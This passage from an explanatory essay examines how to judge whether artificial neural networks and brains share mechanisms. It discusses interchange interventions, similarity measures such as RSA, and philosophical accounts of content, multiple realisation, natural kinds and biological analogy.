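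They evaluate both studies against the way scientists usually discover mechanisms. Researchers divide a system into parts, divide its capacity into operations, and then work out which part performs which operation. Each division is very uncertain on its own, but a successful match between them is evidence that both are right. Bashivan and colleagues began with parts, the V4 neurons they controlled, while Sexton and Love began with an operation, a layer's contribution to recognising objects.

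Grujičić and Illari argue that neither study explains object recognition. Bashivan and colleagues traced the effects of an image as far as V4, but did not test how the changed activity affected later areas or the animal's behaviour. They also drove neurons beyond their usual range, so the neurons may not have been working normally. Sexton and Love followed the activity through to the network's answer, but not to a person's.

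The two studies also matched brain areas to network layers differently. Bashivan and colleagues controlled V4 with a layer assigned to V4, which fits the usual finding that early layers match early visual areas and late layers match late ones. Sexton and Love found that every area they tested, even the earliest, matched late layers best. They suggest that higher areas send information about categories back to early visual cortex. Grujičić and Illari conclude that the evidence does not yet determine which part of the brain does what, although both studies improved prediction or control.

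The conflict may be less serious than it looks. Controlling V4 with one layer does not show that other layers would fail to control it. A late layer is also an easy target for stitching, for the same reason that Smith and colleagues' noise was. The remaining layers need little more than the category, so any brain area from which a linear map can extract the category should do well there. Sexton and Love's result is therefore good evidence that early areas carry information about categories, but weaker evidence that they perform the operations of late layers.

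Grujičić and Illari suggest building networks with an explicit hypothesis about which layer corresponds to which brain area. Another approach is to stimulate the brain directly and measure behaviour. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used models with a simulated map of the cortex to choose where to stimulate high-level visual areas in two macaques. The stimulation changed what the monkeys reported in a recognition task. This links neurons to behaviour, which Bashivan and colleagues' experiment did not do. However, an electrode affects many neurons around it and cannot recreate the exact pattern of activity that an image would evoke.

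### Swapping internal states

In an artificial network, researchers can set any unit to any value, so they can test a proposed algorithm step by step. The usual method is an interchange intervention:

1. Write down the algorithm's intermediate values, and choose which part of the network is supposed to hold each one.
2. Run the network on a source input and record the activity of one of those parts.
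3. Run it on a base input, but replace the activity of that part with the recording.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and check whether the two give the same answer.

If they agree for every swap, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. It leaves out most of the network's detail but correctly predicts what the network does, both normally and when someone changes the intermediate values.

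The subtracting and adding networks from the section on function show how this works. Each detects pictures that are green or square but not both. The subtracting network computes "green or square" minus "green and square", and the adding network computes "green circle" plus "red square". Each network has one unit for each term.

We hypothesize that a network computes an "or" value and an "and" value, then answers 1 only if "or" is 1 and "and" is 0. The base input is a green square, for which both values are 1, and the source input is a red circle, for which both are 0. We assume the second unit holds the "and" value, and replace only that unit's value for the base with its value for the source.

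| | Normal answer for the green square | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed algorithm | 0 | 1 |
| Subtracting network | 0 | 1 |
| Adding network | 0 | 0 |

The networks give the same answer on every ordinary picture, but the swap shows that only one of them follows the algorithm. There are 16 combinations of base and source. If we count any output above 0.5 as a 1, the subtracting network matches the algorithm on all 16 and the adding network on 10. Interchange accuracy needs a baseline, as similarity scores do, because many swaps should not change the answer. A network that we left alone would match the algorithm on 11 combinations, one more than the adding network.

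The values can be spread across several units. If the subtracting network's two units held "or plus and" and "and", we could recover the original values by subtraction, swap one, and convert back. In larger networks, researchers often train a rotation to find the directions that hold each value. To compare two networks, they can test for the same algorithm in both. For example, the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition use different intermediate values, so swapping those values could help distinguish them.

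This kind of test is much harder to run on a brain, because an experimenter would have to replace the activity pattern across a whole population of neurons with the one that another stimulus evoked, without changing anything else.

### How interventions mislead

Interchange interventions provide little evidence if the map between network and algorithm is too flexible. The adding network's input layer holds colour and shape, as in system A, and no part of the network computes "or" or "and". But we can write a lookup table that labels the red circle's pattern "or 0, and 0", the green square's "or 1, and 1", and both the green circle's and the red square's "or 1, and 0", with a tag to tell those two apart.

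To give a green square an "and" value of 0, we look up the pattern for a green circle in the table and put the layer into that state. The network outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. No picture has an "or" value of 0 and an "and" value of 1, but we can assign that combination an unused pattern, such as (2, 2), that makes the network output 0. Every swap then succeeds because the table performs the computation.

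The same trick can align almost any network with any algorithm that gives the same answers, as long as the layer represents different inputs differently. It fails for the adding network's *hidden* layer, which represents red circles and green squares identically. Allowing only linear maps prevents the trick here, since "or" is not a weighted sum of colour and shape. But using that restriction means assuming that networks store their intermediate values linearly, and a network that stores them another way would fail the test even if it followed the algorithm. Choosing a kind of map therefore involves a hypothesis about the network, just as choosing a metric's invariances does.

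Interventions can also attribute a function to the wrong part of a network. The Transmitter describes evidence of these localisation illusions from machine learning. It also describes cases where changing weights outside the part thought to be responsible alters the output in the same way. Suppose one unit is 0 for red pictures and 1 for green ones, but no later layer uses it. A second unit is always 0, but the output would rise if it changed. The network's colour output actually depends on a third unit.

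We now test the direction that points equally along the first two units. The first unit carries colour but has no effect on the output, while the second affects the output but never carries colour. The two units are at (0, 0) for a red picture and (1, 0) for a green one. Swapping the green picture's value along this direction into the red picture moves them to (0.5, 0.5). The change in the second unit moves the output towards "green", which could lead us to conclude wrongly that this direction carries colour to the output. Checking whether the swap produces activity that occurs with ordinary inputs would expose the mistake. This swap doesn't, because ordinary inputs never put the second unit at 0.5.

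Even if each intervention is reliable, a test may require too many to carry out. If a behaviour disappears only when a researcher silences one particular set of units, finding that set could require trying nearly every possible set. Twenty units have about a million possible sets, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The Transmitter notes that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and that even approximate understanding can be intractable.

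These are worst cases, and trained networks may be easier. The circuit searches in language models succeed by testing a small share of the possible interventions, guided by a hypothesis about which parts matter. Swaps are most convincing as tests when rival algorithms predict different answers, as with the "and" swap for the green square.

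## Functional analogy and sameness of kind

Even if we traced every causal step in two systems, we would still have to decide which differences to ignore before calling the systems the same. Philosophers have addressed this choice in debates about what an internal state represents (its *content*), when a model captures a mechanism, and what makes things members of one kind. Distances between activity patterns first came up in the debate about content ten years before neuroscientists began using RSA.

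### Meaning as position

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked people to judge how alike the shapes of 15 US states were. People gave much the same judgements from the names alone as from drawn outlines. To explain how a mental image can stand for a shape without having that shape, Shepard and Chipman proposed a *second-order isomorphism*, in which the relations among brain states match the relations among the things they represent. The brain state for a square need not be square, but it should be more like the brain state for a rectangle than the one for a green flash. RSA applies the same idea to two sets of internal states.

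The philosopher Paul Churchland built a theory of meaning, now known as state-space semantics, on a similar idea. He treated a concept as a region in a space of possible activity patterns, and held that concepts have similar meanings if they occupy similar positions in that space. He illustrated this with a three-dimensional space of faces, although he thought a realistic one would need at least twenty dimensions.

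Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, restate their 1992 objection that a position in a semantic space means nothing until we know what the dimensions stand for. If one dimension is nose width and we replace it with the weight of the face's owner, closeness in the space no longer predicts which faces look alike. We therefore need to know that two people's dimensions mean the same before we can say that their concepts occupy similar positions, but the theory was supposed to do without sameness of meaning. People's dimensions probably differ as well. Suppose you know roughly how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space then has a dimension that mine lacks, and the theory has no rule for comparing our concepts of Nebraska.

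### The reply from distances

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that we can ignore the dimensions. They measured the Euclidean distances between activity patterns within each of two networks, then correlated the two sets of distances, as RSA does. This method works for networks with different numbers of units and doesn't require interpreting any unit.

To test this, they trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received light readings from each sample across the visible spectrum, encoded differently for each "species" of network.

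| Code | What the network received | Correlation of input distances with the real code |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 readings, scaled from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian | Each reading spread over five units | Nearly 1 |
| Binary | The same readings as 96 binary digits | About 0.6 |
| Sequential | The three digits of the sample's number in the list | Almost 0 |

The researchers trained five networks on each code, each with three hidden units. Hidden-layer distances correlated at more than 0.87 between networks with the same code, and at more than 0.8 across the real, Gaussian and binary codes. The binary and real networks were therefore more alike in their hidden layers than in their inputs. The sequential networks matched the others somewhat less well.

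The experiment answers part of the objection, because it compares spaces without matching their dimensions. But the shared labels could explain much of the agreement. Suppose training pushes every hidden unit close to 0 or 1, so that each colour sits near its own corner of a cube. The network can use any five corners to classify the colours, since a plane can separate any corner from the rest. Even if two networks assigned colours to corners at random, distances would be short within colours and long between them in both networks. That alone would make their distances correlate at about 0.8 on average. The hidden units in the trained networks may not have been this close to 0 or 1. Correlating only the distances between different colours would better test whether the networks arranged the colours alike.

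The sequential networks have a more serious problem. The list was in order of colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on, so a network could learn the colours from the sample numbers without any measurement of light. Testing on the held-out samples could not reveal this, because they were every sixth sample on the list and their numbers fell between those of the training samples. The networks would probably label a new red sample at the end of the list as whichever colour came last.

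Laakso and Cottrell hold that points in two spaces represent the same thing if and only if they have the same distance relations. By that standard, the sequential networks come fairly close to representing what the others represent. Yet changing a sample's colour without moving it on the list would not affect those networks. The distances show that two systems arrange the samples alike, which is weaker than showing that they represent the same property. Dujmović and colleagues, who exploit this difference with their planted pixels, reject equating geometry with representation because most psychologists and neuroscientists take representation to be a relation to something in the outside world.

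The method also relies on the outside world to match the points, since Laakso and Cottrell label each pattern with the stimulus that caused it. Without labels, the four coloured shapes in our earlier example could be assigned to the corners of system A's square in eight ways that leave every distance the same. Fodor and Lepore make a related point about Churchland, who by their account came to accept that causal relations to the world fix what the dimensions stand for. They ask why, if causal relations can give a dimension the meaning "red", such relations could not give a concept the meaning "dog" directly, without the space.

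### Neurons and meanings

In their response, Fodor and Lepore accuse Churchland of confusing two kinds of space. The dimensions of a semantic space are properties, such as the width of a nose, while the dimensions that Laakso and Cottrell compared are the activities of units. Finding that two brains with different numbers of neurons are in similar states does not show that those states have similar meanings, even if every mental state is a brain state. Showing that the meanings are similar would take a further argument, which Fodor and Lepore do not find in Churchland.

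One of Fodor and Lepore's examples works less well against comparisons of the distances between concepts. Two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them also has a dimension for animacy and thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. Fodor and Lepore use this case to show that a small semantic space can sit inside a larger one without the concepts staying the same. Correlating the two people's distances would detect the disagreement, though. Suppose both give rocks a hardness of 1, turtles 0.8 and feathers 0, and one of them adds an animacy of 1 for rocks and 0 for the others. The correlation between their distances falls from 1 to 0.39. It would stay at 1 only if the comparison left out the cases on which they disagree.

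A better objection is that small differences can matter a lot. Fodor and Lepore point out that a landscape with a tiger in it may look much like one without, partly because the tiger's stripes camouflage it. An animal's survival can depend on that one difference. A correlation over all distances gives such a difference little weight, as it did with the hard features in Lampinen and colleagues' networks.

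Neuroscientists usually want more evidence than geometry for claims about content. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) write that calling activity a representation implies that later neurons use its information in a way that contributes to behaviour, which researchers can test by manipulating the activity. They add that one could instead describe the brain as a dynamical system, without talk of representation. Besides sensitivity and functional use, Pohl and colleagues ask for evidence of specificity and invariance. A response is *specific* to a feature if it seldom varies unless that feature changes, and *invariant* to other features if changing them makes no difference while that feature is fixed. The sequential networks would fail even the test of sensitivity to colour if we held a sample's list number fixed.

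These standards can assign different contents to states with the same geometry because they make content depend on what a state responds to and what it does. Townsend (2023) extends Laakso and Cottrell's method to evaluate several theories of content on artificial networks, including Churchland's theory and a cluster theory. Under a cluster theory, a cluster might represent the property that its members share and that explains how the network classifies new samples. The networks trained on light readings would then represent colours, while the sequential networks would represent stretches of a list.

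### Mapping a model onto a mechanism

Two systems could also represent the same things but process them differently. Alex Williams, writing in The Transmitter, treats it as an open question how similarity measures can improve our understanding of mechanisms. The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism responsible, and if the dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among those parts.

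A formula that predicts the weighing coin sorter's behaviour from a coin's diameter fails this requirement because no part of the machine responds to diameter. A model with variables for weight, pan depth and chute meets it if, in the machine, weight determines pan depth and pan depth determines which chute the coin enters. A high similarity score is mainly evidence that the variables correspond, not that the dependencies between them do.

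A model doesn't have to include every detail. Grujičić, in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, uses the idea of a mechanism schema, an abstract description that scientists can fill in differently for different cases. "DNA → RNA → protein" is a schema for making proteins, and it is true of cells that differ in many ways. A network without spikes may therefore still share a schema with the brain.

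Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argue that deep networks can meet Kaplan and Craver's requirement at this more abstract level. Their argument has three parts. First, a network takes in images and produces behaviour, so its proposed mechanism must at least be capable of the task. Second, its layers can be mapped onto brain areas, and the right standard for that mapping is how well one animal's brain maps onto another's, which is the idea behind inter-animal transforms. Third, a hard task has fewer solutions than an easy one, so two systems that perform a hard task are more likely to solve it in similar ways.

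The standard for the mapping is the most convincing part, because it comes from data and excludes differences that already exist within a species. The argument from hard tasks is weaker. Sorting and counting both solved Sun and Toneva's list problem, and the most accurate vision networks no longer predict IT best. A task might have to be much harder, or require many abilities at once, to allow only one kind of solution.

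Even an excellent mapping at every stage does not show which stages depend on which. In a network, every signal might reach the IT-like layer through a V4-like layer, while in a brain some signals might bypass V4. If both routes carry much the same information about ordinary images, the network's activity could still closely match activity in V4 and IT. Silencing V4 and its counterpart in the network would reveal the difference, since some IT responses would survive in the brain but not in the network.

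### A generic mechanism

Catherine Stinson offers a different reason why an unrealistic network could explain something about a brain. On her view, both can be instances of a *generic mechanism*, and whatever follows from the generic features holds for both. A researcher could then learn about the mechanism in general by studying the network, much as someone can learn about levers in general from a wooden one.

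Cameron Buckner proposes such a mechanism for vision. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image and then combines nearby results, which is called pooling. If an edge detector gives 0, 0.9 and 0.1 at three neighbouring positions, pooling by taking the maximum gives 0.9. If the edge moves one position to the left, the detector gives 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the maximum is still 0.9. As the network repeats filtering and pooling, it responds to more complex patterns, and its responses depend less on exactly where those patterns appear. Buckner argues that the visual cortex does something similar, with *simple cells* that detect edges at particular positions and *complex cells* that respond to an edge anywhere within a small region.

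This proposal explains how both systems can tolerate small shifts in position. It doesn't specify which features they detect, so a network that recognizes animals by their fur and a brain that recognizes them by their outline could both fit it. To support the proposal, researchers would have to show that complex cells pool the outputs of simple cells and that disrupting the pooling reduces tolerance to shifts. High similarity scores cannot show this, because networks with very different designs match IT about equally well.

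In *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, Kieval (2022) argues that RSA can link networks to brain mechanisms indirectly, through idealised causal patterns that the two share. One such pattern would be that replacing an animate object with an inanimate one moves activity from one region of representational space to another in both the network and IT.

Kieval accepts that researchers' choices affect which patterns appear. In one set of human IT data, the division between faces and bodies was clear when the researchers included only the most responsive voxels, and almost vanished when they included 10,000. Kieval thinks theory gives good reasons to expect that division, so leaving out weakly responsive voxels can reveal real structure. But Kieval warns that it can also favour a preferred hypothesis. The account is sound as a description of how RSA suggests hypotheses,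 but weaker as evidence for a shared mechanism, because the two systems may be responding to different features.

### Which mechanism does the score pick out?

Grujičić objects that RSA doesn't identify a single mechanism in the first place, because different distance measures treat different properties of the activity as important. Suppose three neurons respond to three pictures like this:

| Picture | Activity | Correlation distance from face 1 | Euclidean distance from face 1 |
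|---|---|---|---|
| Face 1 | (1, 2, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| Face 2 | (2, 4, 6) | 0 | 3.74 |
| House | (3, 2, 1) | 2 | 2.83 |

With correlation distance, the faces are identical and the house is as far from them as possible. With Euclidean distance, face 1 is closer to the house than to face 2. Correlation distance is appropriate if the overall strength of the activity doesn't affect how later neurons respond, and Euclidean distance if it does, but researchers seldom test which is true.

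The choice of distance measure can change which hypotheses fit the data. In 2014 Ramírez and colleagues used fMRI to record activity in the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, while people saw faces turned by −90°, −45°, 0°, 45° and 90°. One hypothesis was that each neuron prefers a single view. Another was that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views, such as −45° and 45°, which would be a step towards recognising a face from any angle. Correlation distance favoured the single-view hypothesis, but with Euclidean distance the data fitted both.

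Grujičić concludes that deep networks do not show how the brain *actually* recognises objects, because nobody has established which measure tracks the properties that matter for recognition. Grujičić also argues that they do not show how the brain *possibly* recognises objects, because a useful model of that kind narrows the search for an explanation. Grujičić's example of a useful model is Thomas Schelling's very simple model of segregation, which identifies one factor that can divide neighbourhoods: people's preference not to be in the minority. By contrast, a deep network seems to support opposite hypotheses about overall activity depending on which measure researchers use.

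The first conclusion is well supported. The second goes too far, because a network's mechanism doesn't change with the measure, and it remains undetermined only if we rely on the measures alone. To test whether the overall strength of a layer's activity matters, we can rescale every pattern in that layer to the same strength and see whether the network still names the objects. The result would give us a definite hypothesis to test in the brain.

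Grujičić suggests choosing between measures by checking whether networks that a measure rates as similar also make similar errors. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* does nearly this by comparing the measures with behaviour. Its results give some reason to prefer Procrustes and linear CKA for comparing networks, though a brain might read out its activity differently.

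### One kind, many realisations

People often defend comparisons between networks and brains by saying that the same process can occur in different materials. Hilary Putnam made the classic argument in 1967, reasoning that if hunger has a different physical basis in a mammal than in an octopus, then it is not identical to any one type of physical state. He proposed that mental states are functional states, defined by their relations to inputs, outputs and each other. Different physical systems can then share a mental state, which philosophers call *multiple realisation*, and a silicon system could have the same functional states as a brain. Fodor and Lepore's more everyday examples are amplifiers, which can be vacuum tubes or transistors, and pawns, which can be wooden or plastic.

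Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016) that genuine cases of multiple realisation are rarer than this suggests. On their account, two things multiply realise a kind only if they do the same job and differ in ways that affect *how* they do it. The weighing and rolling coin sorters meet this condition, but steel and plastic copies of the weighing sorter don't.

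The same test applies to networks and brains. If spikes carry only the information that a unit's activation value carries, cells and silicon differ only as materials, like steel and plastic, and the two systems realise recognition in the same way. If the timing of individual spikes contributes to recognition, or if signals from later areas change the activity in earlier ones, the two systems realise recognition differently. Multiple realisation would then explain how they could share a capacity despite having different mechanisms, so it cannot be evidence that their mechanisms are the same.

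William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale added in 1999 that the argument often compares descriptions at different levels of detail. Human and octopus hunger look alike when we describe hunger loosely, as whatever makes an animal seek food, while human and octopus brains look different because we describe them in detail. If we described hunger in as much detail, it would differ between the two species too. Similarly, "recognises objects" may fit both a network and a person, but a closer description of which objects one of them confuses, and under what lighting, may not fit the other.

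### Clusters of properties

Kinds also matter because they let us generalise. If one sample of copper conducts electricity, we expect the next to do so. Richard Boyd explained how this works for categories with no single defining property, such as biological species. On his account, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism. A tiger without stripes is still a tiger because it has most of the other properties, and the same processes of descent and development produced them.

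Applying this account to networks and brains would require a record of successful predictions. Researchers could take properties that occur together in trained networks, such as edge detectors in early layers, tolerance to changes in position and certain patterns of error, and check how many also occur together in the primate visual system. They would then need to find out what holds the cluster together, which could be the training task or the statistics of natural images. A similarity score adds one property to the list, and its value for classification depends on how many of the other properties it predicts.

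Craver argues that if the mechanism behind a cluster determines the kind, we need to know when two mechanisms are of the same type. But there is more than one reasonable way to group mechanisms, as with the two coin sorters or the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition. In Craver's view, the world constrains this choice but doesn't settle it, so people's explanatory interests also play a part.

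Grujičić notes that *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* concludes from the similar scores of its nine networks that they had developed similar representations. The paper attributes their match with human IT to the design features they share. This interpretation groups mechanisms by their representations and ignores the remaining differences in design. An engineer looking for the cause of an error in one of the nine networks would need a finer grouping.

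### Eyes that evolved twice

Biologists have long distinguished similarities by their origin. A *homology* is a similarity that two species inherited from a common ancestor, like the bones in a human arm and a bat's wing. An *analogy* is a similarity that arose separately because the species faced similar demands. For example, fish and octopuses both have eyes with a single lens that focuses an image on a retina, but their last common ancestor, over 500 million years ago, had at most a much simpler light-sensing organ.

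| | Fish | Octopus |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | Sphere, densest at the centre | Sphere, densest at the centre |
| Focal length | About 2.5 times the lens radius | About 2.5 times the lens radius |
| Main lens proteins | Include relatives of heat-shock proteins | Include relatives of a detoxifying enzyme |
| Retina | Light crosses nerve layers first; blind spot | Receptors face the light; no blind spot |
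| Receptors' voltage in light | Falls | Rises |
| Origin of the retina in the embryo | Outgrowth of the brain | Infolding of the skin |

The shared properties follow from optics. Water and the eye's outer surface have similar refractive indices, so light barely bends as it enters the eye, and the lens has to do nearly all the focusing. A uniform sphere as dense as the centre of a fish lens would have a focal length of about 4 radii and blur the image. Making the lens denser towards the centre shortens the focal length and sharpens the focus. A biologist who had studied only fish could therefore predict the structure of an octopus lens, but would wrongly predict a blind spot, because the blind spot results from how the vertebrate retina develops and not from what an eye needs in order to see.

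The comparison also gives only limited support to the idea of a unique solution. Insects see with compound eyes, which have many small lenses, so vision doesn't require a single-lens eye. Fish and octopus eyes also didn't evolve entirely independently. They are analogous as eyes, but they use homologous light-sensitive proteins, and related genes control their development.

A network and a brain have no common ancestor, so the natural comparison for their similarities is analogy in biology. Such an analogy justifies expecting the brain to share a property of the network when there is reason to think that the task or the images demand it. Edge detectors, for example, occur in the primary visual cortex and in the first layer of many trained networks. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field also obtained them from an algorithm designed only to represent patches of natural scenes with few active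 units. That three such different processes produce edge detectors suggests that the structure of natural images favours them, much as optics favours a graded lens.

Pooling, by contrast, was copied from the brain. Kunihiko Fukushima built it into a network in 1980 after reading about simple and complex cells in the visual cortex, and later convolutional networks adopted the design. Its presence in both networks and brains is therefore not evidence that vision requires it. Human labels can also introduce similarities. If people group whales with other mammals and a network learns from their labels, its agreement with people comes partly from those labels.

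Similarities among networks are often closer to homology. Many current models have the same basic architecture and overlapping training data, and some start from the weights of an earlier model. Agreement among a hundred such models is less informative than agreement among a hundred models developed independently, just as a hundred species of fish with eyes inherited from a common ancestor provide only one example of how eyes arose. Unlike evolutionary biologists, researchers can repeat the process. They can train networks with unrelated designs on the same task, and networks with the same design on different tasks, to see which properties depend on the task.

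### Different verdicts on one network

In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one with the matching shape about 96% of the time. A standard ResNet-50 did so about 22% of the time and otherwise chose the one with the matching texture. Some later networks rely much more on shape. Grujičić points out that networks of the types Geirhos and colleagues tested nevertheless match the geometry of human IT about equally well.

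The accounts differ on whether such a network is the same as the brain in content, mechanism or kind, and on what evidence would be relevant.

| Account | Verdict on the texture network | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| State-space semantics | Similar content, as far as the distances match | Distances over a wide range of images |
| Content from causes and use | Different content | Responses when shape and texture vary separately; effects of changing the activity |
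| Kaplan and Craver | Different mechanism if no part of the brain's mechanism corresponds to the texture signal | Interventions on corresponding stages |
| Cao and Yamins | Could be the same at an abstract level | Mappings as good as those between animals, and matching behaviour |
| Buckner and Stinson | Same generic mechanism | Repeated filtering and pooling in both |
| Polger and Shapiro | Multiple realisation, if the two have the same capacity | Differences that affect how each does the job |
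| Boyd | Same kind if a stable cluster of properties extends to both | Successful predictions from one to the other |
| Homology and analogy | Analogous, with some copied parts | Independent origins under the same demands |

Some of these verdicts are compatible. Buckner can call the network and the brain instances of one generic mechanism even though the network fails Kaplan and Craver's requirement for a model of how people recognise cats. The generic description covers filtering and pooling, but an explanation of recognition must also include the features people use.

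The disagreement about content is harder to resolve by changing the level of detail. A defender of state-space semantics can reply that the network and the brain have similar geometries only because researchers tested them on ordinary photographs. If content depends on distances between all *possible* images, including cats with elephant skin, the geometries differ and so do the contents. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that a score from any limited set of images is an estimate that new images could change greatly. It also gives both sides a reason to want an experiment that separates shape from texture.

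The result of Polger and Shapiro's test depends on how we define the capacity. If the capacity is naming objects in ordinary photographs, the network and the brain share it but achieve it in different ways, so they multiply realise it. If it is naming objects by shape whatever their texture, the network doesn't have it. Cao and Yamins face a similar choice when they decide which behaviour a model has to reproduce. A model could pass with photographs but fail with images in which texture and shape conflict.

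Whether it is useful to treat the network and the visual system as one kind depends on what someone wants to predict. Doing so may be enough to predict which ordinary photographs people will find similar, but it would lead to a wrong prediction about what people will see when fog hides an animal's fur and leaves its outline visible.
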